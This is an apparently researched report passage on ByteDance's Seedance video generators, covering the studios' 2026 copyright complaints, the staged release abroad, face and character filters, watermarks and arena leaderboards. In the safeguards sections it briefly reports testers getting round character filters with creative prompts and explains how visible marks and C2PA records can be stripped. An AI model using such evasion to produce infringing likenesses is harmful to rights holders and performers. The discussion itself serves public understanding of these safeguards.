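The model can also fail to keep people consistent or match their lips to the speech when a scene contains several of them. With more than one speaker, it must choose the right face for each line. ByteDance Seed's *Sound and Vision, All in One Take* (2025) listed conversations, singing and stability in complex movement as weaknesses of Seedance 1.5 pro. ByteDance's evaluators found clear improvements in singing and movement in Seedance 2.0.

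Written text is also difficult. Seedance 2.0 is much better than its predecessor at producing signs and captions, but it still makes mistakes when reproducing text from a reference. Viewers notice a wrong stroke in a letter more easily than a misplaced leaf on a tree. Compression may add to the problem, because small lettering covers only a few pixels.

In complicated edits, Seedance 2.0 may ignore part of the request or change something the user wanted to keep. ByteDance found both faults in every model it tested for editing. When Seedance 2.0 continues a story, colours can shift, and characters can vanish or appear twice.

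Seamless extension was Seedance 2.0's weakest task with reference inputs. The model scored 1.93 out of 3 for following instructions, compared with 2.78 for Google's Veo 3.1. The scores are not quite comparable because Veo could extend only videos it had made, while Seedance accepted any footage.

When users supplied both an opening picture and a clip to imitate, a version of Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 barely altered the picture, while Seedance 2.0 changed it much more. However, Kling produced weaker movement. A user who needs a product or a face to stay exactly as it is might reasonably prefer Kling.

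### Seedance 2.5 and the 4K version

ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026. The company says the new model builds on the architecture of Seedance 2.0, and the most visible changes are higher limits.

| | Seedance 2.0 (April 2026) | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip in one pass | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Reference images | 9 | 30 |
| Reference clips | 3 | 10 |
| Reference recordings | 3 | 10 |
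| Highest resolution | 720p | 1080p, later 4K |

A thirty-second clip can show a short sequence of events. In one of ByteDance's examples, a singer leaves her dressing room, walks down a corridor, meets her dancers and goes on stage, all in a single shot. Users can also extend a clip several times, making it several minutes long. ByteDance says the characters, setting and pace stay consistent throughout. This would be a major improvement on the extension results for Seedance 2.0, but the launch post supports the claim mainly with examples the company chose.

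Users of Seedance 2.5 can also control a video by time. One sample prompt, for a scene from Peking opera, gives separate instructions for seconds 0 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, with different characters and camera movements in each part. Timestamps also let a creator change one section without generating the whole video again, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026). Other additions that suit professional film work include better handling of green screens and changes to the camera's viewpoint. The model can also use a clay render, a plain 3D preview without colours or surface detail, as a guide.

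At launch, Seedance 2.5 was available through Jimeng and the professional version of Doubao. Yicai's *字节跳动发布新一代视频创作模型Seedance 2.5* (2026) reported that other companies' software would soon get access through Volcano Engine. The API opened on 7 August, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*, a column that is promotional in tone but useful for its dates. On 22 September ByteDance added a draft mode, which lets users try an idea at 480p, faster and more cheaply, and produce the final clip at 1080p once they are satisfied.

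ByteDance then gave the 4K version to 20 studios and directors for testing on 22 October and opened the API to everyone on 16 November. Small facial expressions and subtle movements matter more on a cinema screen than on a phone. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) reported that, according to Volcano Engine, training for this version emphasised them.

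A 4K frame, at 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, has nine times as many pixels as a 720p frame. If Seedance 2.5 compressed video at the same rate as Seedance 1.0, a five-second 4K clip would contain about one million tokens, compared with 50,000 for the 480p clip described earlier, and attention within each frame would require about 400 times as many pairings. Seedance 1.0 avoided much of this work by making a small video and enlarging it. DoNews describes the 4K version as native generation, which suggests that ByteDance no longer relies on simple enlargement, but does not explain the method.

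### Seedance Space and the reported plan for Seedance 3.0

On 2 December ByteDance launched Seedance Space, which makes video for a virtual-reality headset, the PICO Space Pro. Lignel (2026) reports in *ByteDance Seedance Space generates 180-degree 3D video for PICO's new headset* that ByteDance built it on Seedance 2.5. The video covers 180 degrees, so the viewer can look to either side. It is also stereoscopic, which means each eye sees a slightly different picture to give an impression of depth. Mismatches between the two pictures can spoil that impression.

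ByteDance also develops models for sound alone. On 1 December TechNode reported the launch of Seed Audio 1.5, which accepts video references and offers separate audio tracks. Separate tracks let editors change the music without changing the dialogue.

The next main version, Seedance 3.0, may arrive in late December 2026, but the evidence for this date is thin. It comes from a social media post on 30 November by Junie Lau, a film-maker who works with AI, and Chinese media then reported the post. As of 1 December, ByteDance had not announced a release date or any features.

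## Hollywood's complaint and the staged release of Seedance 2.0 abroad

ByteDance announced Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, and by the end of the month at least five Hollywood studios had formally demanded that it stop infringing their copyrights. The company delayed the model's release abroad and added restrictions. From late March it released the model to one group of countries after another, reaching the United States on 7 April. In August it signed an agreement with the studios' trade association. As of early December, no studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance.

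### The clips of February 2026

On 11 February, a day before the official announcement, the film-maker Ruairi Robinson posted the best-known clip on X. In it, the actors Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt seem to fight on a rooftop. Robinson described it as the result of "a 2 line prompt" in his post, which PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reproduces.

Other users made clips with famous characters. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* mentions a lightsaber duel between Darth Vader and Deadpool and a shortened *Lord of the Rings*. Another clip showed Luffy from the Japanese series *One Piece* fighting Goku from *Dragon Ball*. One user put a shot from the racing film *F1* beside a nearly identical Seedance version and claimed the copy cost nine cents. Some clips drew millions of views.

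These examples involve different people's rights. The rooftop fight shows two real men and need not copy any film. The duel shows two characters owned by Disney, both masked, so it need not show any actor's face.

### Who objected

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, objected on launch day. Its chief executive, Charles Rivkin, said ByteDance had released a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement" and should stop at once, Screen Daily reported. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the model the next day.

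Disney then sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand that has no legal force of its own but often precedes a lawsuit. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures followed within about a week. Some later reports count six studios. ArcaMax quoted Netflix as calling Seedance "a high-speed privacy engine", where "privacy" is almost certainly a slip for "piracy".

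On 20 February the MPA sent ByteDance its own cease-and-desist letter. It was the association's first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). ByteDance had already promised better safeguards, but the MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and asked for a written account of specific measures by 27 February.

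The studios' letters combined several complaints that a court would treat separately. The legal tests below come from US law, since the studios would most likely sue in the United States.

### The claim about training

Warner Bros. accused ByteDance of using its material to train Seedance. Sony asked ByteDance to remove Sony's works from the training data, according to *Seedance 2.0 sparks a backlash in the film studio industry* (2026) by the European Commission's IP Helpdesk.

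To win on this point, a studio would have to prove that it owned the copyright and that ByteDance had copied the work. The copying could have happened before anyone typed a prompt, because a company has to copy videos to store them and train on them.

Outsiders would find it hard to prove that ByteDance trained Seedance 2.0 on the studios' films, since the company has not disclosed its training data. The clips offer some indirect evidence. A model that can draw a recognisable Darth Vader has almost certainly learned from pictures of him, but these could have come from trailers, fan videos or photographs of toys. Even a nearly exact copy of a film shot may not show that the film was in the training data, because the user may have uploaded the original as a reference. A lawsuit would let the studios demand ByteDance's internal records.

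ByteDance would have at least two defences. It could argue that it trained the model abroad, because American copyright law generally does not apply to copying that takes place entirely outside the country. ByteDance has not said where the training took place. It could also argue fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the type of work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. American courts have not settled how fair use applies to generative AI.

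ByteDance has publicly addressed what users can generate but has largely left the training claim unanswered. In court, it might offer a defence similar to that of the image generator Midjourney, which Disney and other studios sued in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney replied that it does not reproduce its training material but uses patterns and techniques learned from it, as an artist would.

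### The claim about characters

Disney accused ByteDance of a "virtual smash-and-grab", saying the company was reproducing and distributing Disney's characters and creating new works based on them. The clips included Spider-Man, Darth Vader and Grogu (Baby Yoda), ProPakistani reported.

American courts can protect a character separately from the films it appears in if it is distinctive enough and keeps its recognisable traits. A studio can therefore ask a court to compare a generated clip with the character without first finding out what was in the training data. Such a claim is easier to prove than one about training, which is probably why the MPA's letter gave so many examples of characters.

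It is harder to decide who is responsible for the copy, because ByteDance supplied the model but a user asked for Spider-Man. Midjourney has argued that it cannot actively police tens of millions of users and has to rely on copyright owners to notify it of infringements. The studios could respond that the company that runs the model produces the clip on its own computers, and that it encouraged infringement. In September 2025 Disney and other studios sued MiniMax, a Chinese company that had marketed its video generator, Hailuo AI, as "a Hollywood studio in your pocket", a slogan that could count heavily against it.

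Robinson and other users made Seedance's most famous clips, so the studios would need other evidence that ByteDance encouraged infringement. The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for systemic infringement* (2026) reports one possible argument from Warner Bros., that generative AI companies tend to infringe first, as a form of marketing, and add safeguards only when lawyers complain. The MPA likewise argued that infringement was a deliberate feature of the model.

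Sony went further and called the infringement "willful", citing the lack of visible safeguards at launch, according to No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement*. A court can normally award up to $30,000 for each infringed work without proof of the owner's actual loss, but the limit rises to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, which would make a large difference for a studio with hundreds of films.

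The studios also had a licensing market to protect. Disney had licensed characters to OpenAI two months earlier, and such licences would have been harder to sell if the same characters were available free elsewhere.

ByteDance told the BBC that it respects intellectual property and was working on stronger protections. It did not initially explain what it would change.

### The claim about likeness

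SAG-AFTRA was instead mainly concerned with the use of performers' faces and voices, which copyright does not protect. In the United States, performers rely mostly on the right of publicity, which varies by state. In California, for example, a person generally has to show that someone used their identity without consent, benefited from it, and caused them harm. Courts also protect some uses, including satire, as free expression.

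This right belongs to the performer. A studio cannot sue over Cruise's face simply because he appears in its films. Even if Disney licensed every character it owns to ByteDance, actors could still object to Seedance. Cruise or Pitt would have to decide whether to sue the user who made the clip, ByteDance or both. Neither appears to have sued.

ByteDance responded most concretely to this complaint. On 15 February Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, said that Seedance 2.0 would temporarily stop generating realistic human faces and protected characters. The date and details need some caution because they come from a timeline that Caixin labels as AI-generated, attached to its article *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026). They are consistent with The Decoder's report of 16 February that ByteDance had announced restrictions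 after hearing from Disney.

### The delay

ByteDance had first planned to open the API on 24 February. That date passed, and the company then planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March. BytePlus, its cloud service abroad, would offer the model to start-ups and larger companies, while consumers outside China would get a separate app.

Press reports on 14 and 15 March said ByteDance had paused this plan. The Decoder, citing The Information, wrote that the company's lawyers were dealing with unresolved issues while its engineers built safeguards against further infringement. On 16 March people close to ByteDance confirmed the pause to Caixin.

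Seedance 2.0 remained available in China under tighter controls. Paying users complained that the new filters rejected many more harmless requests. Business customers could distribute their videos only within China, and reportedly had to commit at least 10 million yuan, about $1.45 million, before ByteDance would negotiate. These restrictions made it less likely that an embarrassing clip would reach American viewers.

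On 17 March two American senators, Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch, urged ByteDance to shut the model down. They also wanted it to remove unlicensed works from its data and dismissed its promises of better safeguards as "a delay tactic", according to *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’* (2026), published by Blackburn's office. In their letter, they described ByteDance as bringing Seedance into American markets, although the company did not release it there until three weeks later.

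### Release by country

By 25 March, less than two weeks after the first reports of the pause, ByteDance was offering Seedance 2.0 abroad through CapCut. CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) gives the order of the release.

| Date in 2026 | New CapCut markets |
|---|---|
| By 25 March | Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Mexico, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam |
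| 25 March | More countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East |
| 28 March | More countries in Africa, South America, Europe and the Middle East |
| 31 March | Japan |
| 7 April | United States |

News organisations in Asia dated the second step to Thursday 26 March, probably because of the time difference. They also listed Southeast Asia among the regions it covered. Free Malaysia Today's *ByteDance quietly rolls out Seedance 2.0 globally*, for example, did so when quoting CapCut's announcement on X. At each stage the model was available only to paying users, and at first only to some of them.

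CapCut did not explain why it chose the first seven countries. They are large markets for mobile apps, far from American courts and film studios. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) noted that the list left out the United States and India, which it called ByteDance's most complicated markets for regulation. Starting elsewhere let the company try its filters on real users before American lawyers could easily test them.

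BytePlus also opened its API to business customers in more than 100 countries, again excluding the United States, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100+ countries*. It was still unclear then whether Americans would ever get the model, so the API probably opened shortly before CapCut's American release on 7 April.

### Access in the United States

The release in the United States was gradual. No Film School reported that CapCut warned the model might take some time to reach everyone. By then the studios' complaints were about two months old, and neither side had announced a settlement. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* described the dispute as still unresolved after the American release.

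CapCut's release did not necessarily open the BytePlus API to American businesses, and it is unclear whether ByteDance has done so since. Software companies could also use Seedance 2.0 through other providers, such as Higgsfield.

The next version, Seedance 2.5, again went to other countries first. On 31 July CapCut said it would begin offering the model within a week to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. The list in CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5 and Dola Seedream 5.0* (2026) did not include the United States, although in the same announcement CapCut made a new version of Seedream, ByteDance's image generator, available to American subscribers.

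CapCut gave no reason for the difference. Copyright may have played a part, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the MPA had also complained about Seedream. It is unclear whether American CapCut users have since received Seedance 2.5.

### The restriction on real faces

Before the release abroad, ByteDance's safety and intellectual property teams tested Seedance 2.0 with an outside company that specialises in finding ways round safeguards. ByteDance has not named the company or published the test results.

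The simplest of the resulting restrictions is that CapCut does not let people make videos from images or videos that contain real faces. It checks each file when the user uploads it, before generating a video. CapCut has not described the software, which presumably finds any faces and estimates whether they belong to real people or to drawn or computer-generated characters.

This check does not have to identify anyone, so it needs no list of celebrities and protects an unknown teenager as well as Tom Cruise. But it does not account for consent, so users cannot make videos of themselves, which OpenAI's Sora app allowed.

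The upload check may miss a face that is small, blurred or partly hidden, or wrongly reject a realistic character that the user invented. It also cannot catch a face that the model generates from text, so it would not have stopped the clip that started the dispute if Robinson used only the two-line prompt he mentioned. For such cases, CapCut relies on its rule against unauthorised likenesses and on separate checks of prompts and finished videos.

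Voices may be another gap. Seedance accepts sound recordings, but CapCut's description of the face restriction mentions only images and videos. A user could therefore upload an actor's voice unless another check caught it.

BytePlus lets approved business customers choose from a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or use a real person who has given explicit permission. The second option suits advertisers and film companies, which normally sign contracts with performers anyway. It requires someone to check that the permission is genuine, which is harder to automate than detecting a face.

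### Filters for protected characters

Characters are harder to filter, because the software must distinguish a particular superhero from superheroes in general. CapCut blocks prompts and uploads that break its rules, and its software reviews the finished video before the user sees it. It also monitors content, accepts reports from users and works with copyright owners.

Checking the prompt is quick and uses little computing power because ByteDance can reject a request before generating the video. The check works best when the user names the character. Descriptions without the name are harder to catch, and names that are also ordinary words are ambiguous. If ByteDance rewrites prompts as it did for Seedance 1.0, checking only the user's original wording would miss anything the rewriter added. ByteDance has not said which text it checks.

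A check on the finished video can catch a character the user never named. It has to recognise the character from different angles, in unfamiliar clothes or in another drawing style, probably by comparing frames with examples of protected characters. It therefore works less well for obscure characters than for Spider-Man, and it cannot recognise a new character until someone adds examples of it. This is one reason ByteDance needs help from the studios, which know what they own and what they are about to release.

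Choosing how strict to make the filter is difficult because a stricter one also tends to refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every 10,000 requests would produce a protected character. A filter that stops 95 of them and wrongly rejects 2% of the other 9,900 will refuse 198 legitimate requests, about twice the number it correctly stops. If ByteDance makes the filter stricter, so that it stops 99 of the 100 but wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, it will refuse 495 legitimate requests, which is 297 more mistakes to prevent four more infringements. The complaints from paying users in China are what one would expect if ByteDance had suddenly made its filter stricter.

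A filter also cannot easily distinguish lawful uses from infringement, because they look the same from the picture alone. A parody may be lawful even though it shows the character clearly, and a studio's own employee may have the right to make the clip.

The Next Web reported in March that testers had got round the filters by using creative prompts to produce characters that resembled a real person or a protected figure without quite reproducing them. It did not name the testers or say how often they succeeded. Such imitations are also legally difficult, since a court would have to decide whether they were similar enough to infringe.

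These filters do not change what the model has learned. If ByteDance trained Seedance on a film without permission, blocking that film's characters would reduce the harm from generated clips but would not undo the original copying. To meet Sony's demand, ByteDance would probably have to remove the works from its training data and retrain the model.

The filters may also differ between services. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* found it unclear whether CapCut's safeguards also applied to videos made through other companies' APIs. Restrictions in CapCut's own software would not automatically cover clips made elsewhere, while checks on ByteDance's servers could cover all clips.

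### Watermarks

CapCut marks Seedance videos in three ways after generating them. These marks can help people recognise an infringing clip or trace where it came from, but they don't stop a user from making one.

The visible watermark shows viewers that AI made the video. They need no special software to see it, but someone can crop it out, cover it or blur it. Many viewers may also miss a small label in a clip of only a few seconds.

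CapCut also attaches Content Credentials, a digitally signed record of where a file came from, which other websites can read. The record follows a technical standard called C2PA. The signature lets others detect changes to the record, but it cannot stop someone from removing the whole record. Websites sometimes remove it when they process an upload, and a screen recording of the video does not carry it over. The lack of credentials therefore does not show that a video is real.

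The invisible watermark is meant to last longer. ByteDance has not published its method, but such systems commonly make changes throughout the picture that are too small for a viewer to notice, in a pattern that software can detect. Because the pattern extends over many pixels and frames, part of it may remain after someone crops or compresses the clip, though heavy editing can still destroy it. ByteDance says the mark will help it identify Seedance videos even after people have shared or altered them elsewhere. The American Bazaar suggested that this could help with copyright owners' takedown requests.

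A watermark can show that a clip came from Seedance, which would be useful evidence in court, but not whether the clip copied anything. Someone still has to notice the clip and compare it with a protected work, and by then it may have had millions of views.

Besides copyright, regulation was a reason for adding the marks. The Next Web pointed out that the European Union's AI Act was due to require providers to label AI-generated content in a machine-readable form starting in August 2026.

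### The agreement of August 2026

On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding. It applies worldwide to Seedance and Seedream, according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026). The services it covers include TikTok, CapCut, Dreamina and the separate joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States.

Both sides said talks had begun soon after the February letter. Rivkin, whose organisation had accused ByteDance of systemic infringement, now described months of "constructive engagement". ByteDance's chief lawyer, John Rogovin, called the memorandum a framework for working together as the technology develops. According to the announcement, ByteDance had also improved protections in Seedance 2.5 and the latest Seedream.

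The studios clearly thought the safeguards had improved, and they had little reason to flatter ByteDance. But outsiders cannot check how much better the filters are, because neither side published test results and TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* noted that specific details were not readily available. The public does not know what happens if the filters fail, whether ByteDance paid anything, or whether the studios gave up any right to sue.

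TheWrap described the memorandum as covering how AI models can draw on existing films and television programmes, which could suggest a licence. The two sides' own statements describe protections against unauthorised use, but do not mention training or permission to use any character. Actors are in much the same position as before, because the MPA represents studios and SAG-AFTRA was not announced as a party.

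On 5 August Disney (2026) announced a separate agreement with TikTok that would give creators material from hundreds of its films and series to use in short videos, some of which would also appear on Disney+. The programme was to start in the United States. The agreement is not a Seedance licence, and the announcement mentions neither Seedance nor AI-generated video.

凤凰网's *字节跳动Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026) nevertheless credited both agreements with helping Seedance's overseas revenue grow. The memorandum could plausibly have reassured foreign customers who feared legal trouble, but the TikTok agreement's link to that growth is much weaker.

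### Lawsuits and government action

The European Commission's IP Helpdesk reviewed the dispute on 6 March and found no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0. None appears to have followed, although Disney and other studios had already sued MiniMax over similar complaints. One likely reason is that ByteDance had more to lose from a delay. The studios' letters helped to hold up a global launch within weeks, whereas a lawsuit could have taken years. ByteDance was also willing to negotiate, and the studios may have preferred to influence its filters directly.

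Japan's government became involved because some of the clips used anime characters. According to Caixin's AI-generated timeline, the minister Kimi Onoda said on 13 February that Japan would look into the matter and contact ByteDance. On 26 February she confirmed that the authorities had asked the company for adjustments. CapCut released Seedance 2.0 in Japan about a month later. It is unclear what changes Japan requested or whether the inquiry has formally ended.

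The same timeline presents the restrictions of 15 February as ByteDance's own decision and does not mention any order from Chinese regulators.

ByteDance faces a lawsuit in the United States over how it trained other video models. Ted Entertainment, which runs YouTube channels, accuses it of wrongly collecting YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo. In early October 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley allowed the lawsuit to proceed, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The ruling does not establish that the accusation is true, but if the case continues, ByteDance may have to disclose how it collects video for training.

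## How video models are ranked, and the anonymous debut of HappyHorse-1.0

Video generators are hard to compare because a prompt has no single correct answer. Two excellent clips of a horse crossing a river may have almost nothing in common. The best-known rankings are therefore based on which of two clips people prefer. One of these rankings made HappyHorse-1.0 famous in April 2026, three days before Alibaba said the model was its own.

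### Blind votes and Elo scores

A blind-vote arena is a website that shows visitors two clips, made by different models from the same prompt, and asks them to pick one. Visitors don't know which model made which clip, so a model's reputation can't influence their votes. Two arenas come up most often in news about these models. One belongs to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results in tables such as its *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* (2026). The other is Arena, formerly LMArena, which researchers from UC Berkeley created.

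Both turn the votes into Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning, and a formula converts it into a prediction:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Two models with the same score should each win half the votes. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a model with a 400-point lead should win ten votes for each one it loses, or about 91%. A model that leads by 14 points should win only about 52% of the votes, rising to about 58.5% at 60 points, 64% at 100 and 76% at 200.

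The simplest way to compute the scores is to adjust them after each vote. The winner gains a fixed number, say 20, multiplied by the probability that it would have lost, and the loser drops by the same amount. A model with an 84-point lead should win 61.9% of the time, so it gains 7.6 points for a win and loses 12.4 for a defeat. If it does win 61.9% of its votes, the gains and losses cancel out and the gap stays the same. If it wins more often, the gap grows. Large arenas often fit all the votes together instead, so that their order doesn't matter, but the scores mean the same thing.

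The starting level is arbitrary. In its table for video with sound, Artificial Analysis gives Seedance 1.5 pro a score of exactly 1,000 with no margin of error, which suggests that it scores every other model relative to that one. The same model can therefore score 1,450 on one site and 1,211 on another.

Elo also assumes that one number can describe how good a model is. If HappyHorse leads Seedance by 84 points and Seedance leads Kling by 23, HappyHorse leads Kling by 107 and should win 65% of the votes between them. Actual votes may not fit this pattern. One model may be best at faces and another at explosions, and their order will then depend on which prompts come up.

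### The first days of HappyHorse-1.0

Artificial Analysis announced HappyHorse-1.0 on X on Tuesday 7 April and called it "pseudonymous", according to *What Is HappyHorse-1.0?* (2026), a blog post by Cutout.Pro, which sells AI tools. The name came with no company, team or paper. HappyHorse went straight to first place for text-to-video without sound, with a score of 1347, according to Machine Heart's *HappyHorse 1.0 Tops AI Video Ranking, Leaving Seedance 2.0 74 Points Behind*.

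HappyHorse's score changed slightly as votes came in. On 8 April it was 1355 ± 11 from 5,062 comparisons, while Seedance 2.0 had 1273 ± 8 from 8,130, according to *Happy Horse 1.0* (2026), a post on the programmers' site dev.to about what was and wasn't known about the model. Cutout.Pro later found scores of about 1364 and 1269. A version of the Artificial Analysis table from about May lists them as 1357 and 1273.

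HappyHorse's lead thus varied between 74 and 95 points. The May gap of 84 points is well outside the margin of error and predicts that voters comparing the two models on the same prompt would prefer HappyHorse about 62% of the time. Somebody who tried both on only a handful of prompts could therefore easily have concluded that Seedance was better.

Seedance and HappyHorse scored almost the same when their videos had sound. In April, they were 5 points apart in text-to-video and 2 points apart when starting from a picture, according to *why happyhorse top ai video leaderboard 2026* (2026) by WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to video models. By about May, both scored 1211 in text-to-video. Voters preferred HappyHorse's silent videos, so they evidently liked either Seedance's sound or how well it fitted the picture. Arenas record only which video a voter chose, so the votes can't show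 which of these mattered.

On 10 April Alibaba confirmed that the innovation unit of Alibaba Token Hub had developed HappyHorse, TechNode reported. The team's leader was Zhang Di, formerly of Kling. Alibaba said it was still testing the model internally and that the API would open soon. The API was due in late April, but Artificial Analysis still listed its price as "Coming soon" in the table from about May, so either the opening was limited or the table was out of date.

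TechNode gives no reason for the anonymity. Releasing a model anonymously spares its developer embarrassment if the model does badly, and a successful model attracts more attention when its maker is unknown than when it is another launch from a big company.

Anonymous entry can also distort a ranking. A company could enter several versions of a model and claim only the one that scored best, which would partly reward luck. But luck could not explain much of HappyHorse's lead. With a margin of error of 11 points, the best of five equally good versions would score six or seven points too high on average. There is also no evidence that Alibaba entered more than one.

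### Was it daVinci-MagiHuman?

While the maker was unknown, one popular theory was that HappyHorse was really daVinci-MagiHuman, an open model that anyone can download. The theory was based on a website using the HappyHorse name, which described a single-stream transformer with 40 layers and 15 billion parameters (weights), the same as daVinci-MagiHuman.

The makers of daVinci-MagiHuman are SII-GAIR, a research group in which Pengfei Liu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University is a project leader, and Sand.ai, a Chinese video start-up. *Speed by Simplicity* (Chern, Teng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as "single-stream", which means that text, video and sound go through the network as one long sequence of tokens. Seedance 1.5 pro, by contrast, has separate branches for video and sound. In daVinci-MagiHuman, only the first four and last four layers have separate weights for each kind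 of data. The 32 layers in between use the same weights for all three, which makes the program simpler and easier to speed up.

The network also does not receive the remaining noise level as an input, as diffusion models normally do, and has to infer it from the latents. To keep training stable, Chern and colleagues multiply the output of each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) by a learned value between 0 and 1.

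The model first makes a 256p video in eight steps. To reach a higher resolution, it enlarges the latents, adds noise and cleans them up in five more steps. This second pass also uses the sound from the first as a guide, because a mouth at 256p may be too blurred to match to speech. A five-second clip at 1080p takes 38.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 chip, including 31 seconds for the enlargement.

The daVinci-MagiHuman model is real and fairly well documented, but its match with HappyHorse's supposed specifications shows very little. Alibaba said that HappyHorse had no official website, after several unofficial ones had appeared. Anyone who set up such a site to attract curious visitors could have copied the figures from the daVinci-MagiHuman paper. The match would then show only that the site's owner had read the paper or believed the theory.

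Even if the figures were correct, two models could have the same size and number of layers and still differ in their training data, training method and every weight. Shared parts are also common in this field. For example, daVinci-MagiHuman uses the encoder from Alibaba's Wan2.2 but is not considered an Alibaba model.

The published test results allow a rough check. Chern and colleagues had ten people each judge 100 pairs of clips, with one clip from daVinci-MagiHuman and the other from LTX 2.3, another open model. daVinci-MagiHuman won 60.9% of these comparisons, lost 21.9% and tied the rest. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 69.5%, equivalent to a lead of about 143 Elo points. In Artificial Analysis's ranking for video with sound, HappyHorse leads the two versions of LTX 2.3 by 235 and 253 points. This suggests that HappyHorse is clearly the stronger model, but the prompts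 and voters were different, and a later version of daVinci-MagiHuman could have been better than the published one.

Alibaba's statement is better evidence than any of this. The company named its own unit as the developer, and it owns neither SII-GAIR nor Sand.ai. Alibaba's team could still have borrowed ideas or even weights from a public model, but no one has produced evidence that it did.

### What Alibaba disclosed, and what came next

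In its 10 April statement, as TechNode reported it, Alibaba did not disclose HappyHorse's size, design or training data. It described the model only as part of a wider effort to explore new forms of interaction with AI. Outsiders know even less about HappyHorse than about Seedance 2.0, for which ByteDance published detailed test results.

HappyHorse's weights do not appear to be public either. Artificial Analysis marks open models in its tables and names LTX-2.3 Fast, with 976 points, as the best open model with sound. HappyHorse has 1211 points, so Artificial Analysis apparently does not count it as open. Around the start of September, Arena's *text to video* ranking also listed Alibaba Token Hub's entry as proprietary.

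The only model from the business group in that table is HappyHorse-1.0, which ranked tenth with 1427 points. Any successor Alibaba had released by then had not entered Arena's ranking.

Alibaba's best entry was now from its older Wan series. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Wan 3.0 entered Arena's video ranking in the top three in the week to 6 September. It scored about 1494, 67 points above HappyHorse, and at that gap it would be expected to win nearly 60% of votes between the two. The teams behind the models had been in the same division since June, but Alibaba has not announced that it will drop HappyHorse.

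### Seedance, Veo and Sora on Arena

Arena's results also show where Sora stood when OpenAI gave it up. On 6 March, Google's models held the top three places and OpenAI's best model was fourth, only 14 points behind the leader (Arena, 2026). Given the margin of error, that model's true rank could have been anywhere from first to eighth. The highest-ranked Chinese model, from Alibaba, was eighth, though Seedance 2.0 was not yet on the list.

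Eighteen days later OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Whatever the reasons, Arena's voters had not decided that its clips were poor.

Artificial Analysis had more Chinese models near the top of its rankings than Arena did. On 15 February, five of its top ten text-to-video models and six of its top nine image-to-video models were Chinese, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026). Three weeks later, Arena's top ten included only one Chinese model. The two sites had different voters and prompts, and did not list all the same models. Commentators on either side of the debate over whether Chinese models had already overtaken Sora could cite a ranking in support.

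Seedance 2.0 changed the rankings on Arena. On 8 April it had 1450 points, against 1371 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 1364 for Sora 2 Pro, according to ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0*. The formula predicts it would win 61% of votes against Veo and 62% against Sora. Arena marked the score as preliminary because it came from only 2,702 votes, but the score changed little. On 12 May, ByteDance's leading model had 1457 points from more than 22,000 votes, according to Arena (2026).

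| Best text-to-video score on Arena in 2026 | 6 March | 8 April | 12 May | About 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1381 | 1371 | 1372 | 1515 |
| OpenAI | 1367 | 1364 | 1368 | 1367 |
| ByteDance | 1255 | 1450 | 1457 | 1482 |
| Alibaba Token Hub (HappyHorse) | – | – | 1435 | 1427 |

OpenAI's score hardly moved in six months, but its rank fell from fourth to eleventh as other companies released better models.

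Next to each rank, Arena prints a "rank spread", which is the margin of error for that rank. Seedance's spread was 1 to 1, meaning that no other model was close enough to be the real leader. Veo 3.1's spread was 2 to 9. ByteDance misreads Seedance's spread as a sign that the model was best in every respect.

HappyHorse never led Seedance on Arena the way it did on Artificial Analysis. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* gives Seedance 1460 and HappyHorse 1444 in text-to-video, and 1454 and 1444 in image-to-video. Sound probably explains much of the difference between the two leaderboards. Several Arena entries, such as "veo-3.1-audio", have "audio" in their names, so voters there could presumably hear the clips. If so, Arena's near-tie agrees with the Artificial Analysis ranking for video with sound, and only the silent ranking that made HappyHorse famous differs.

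### ByteDance's own test

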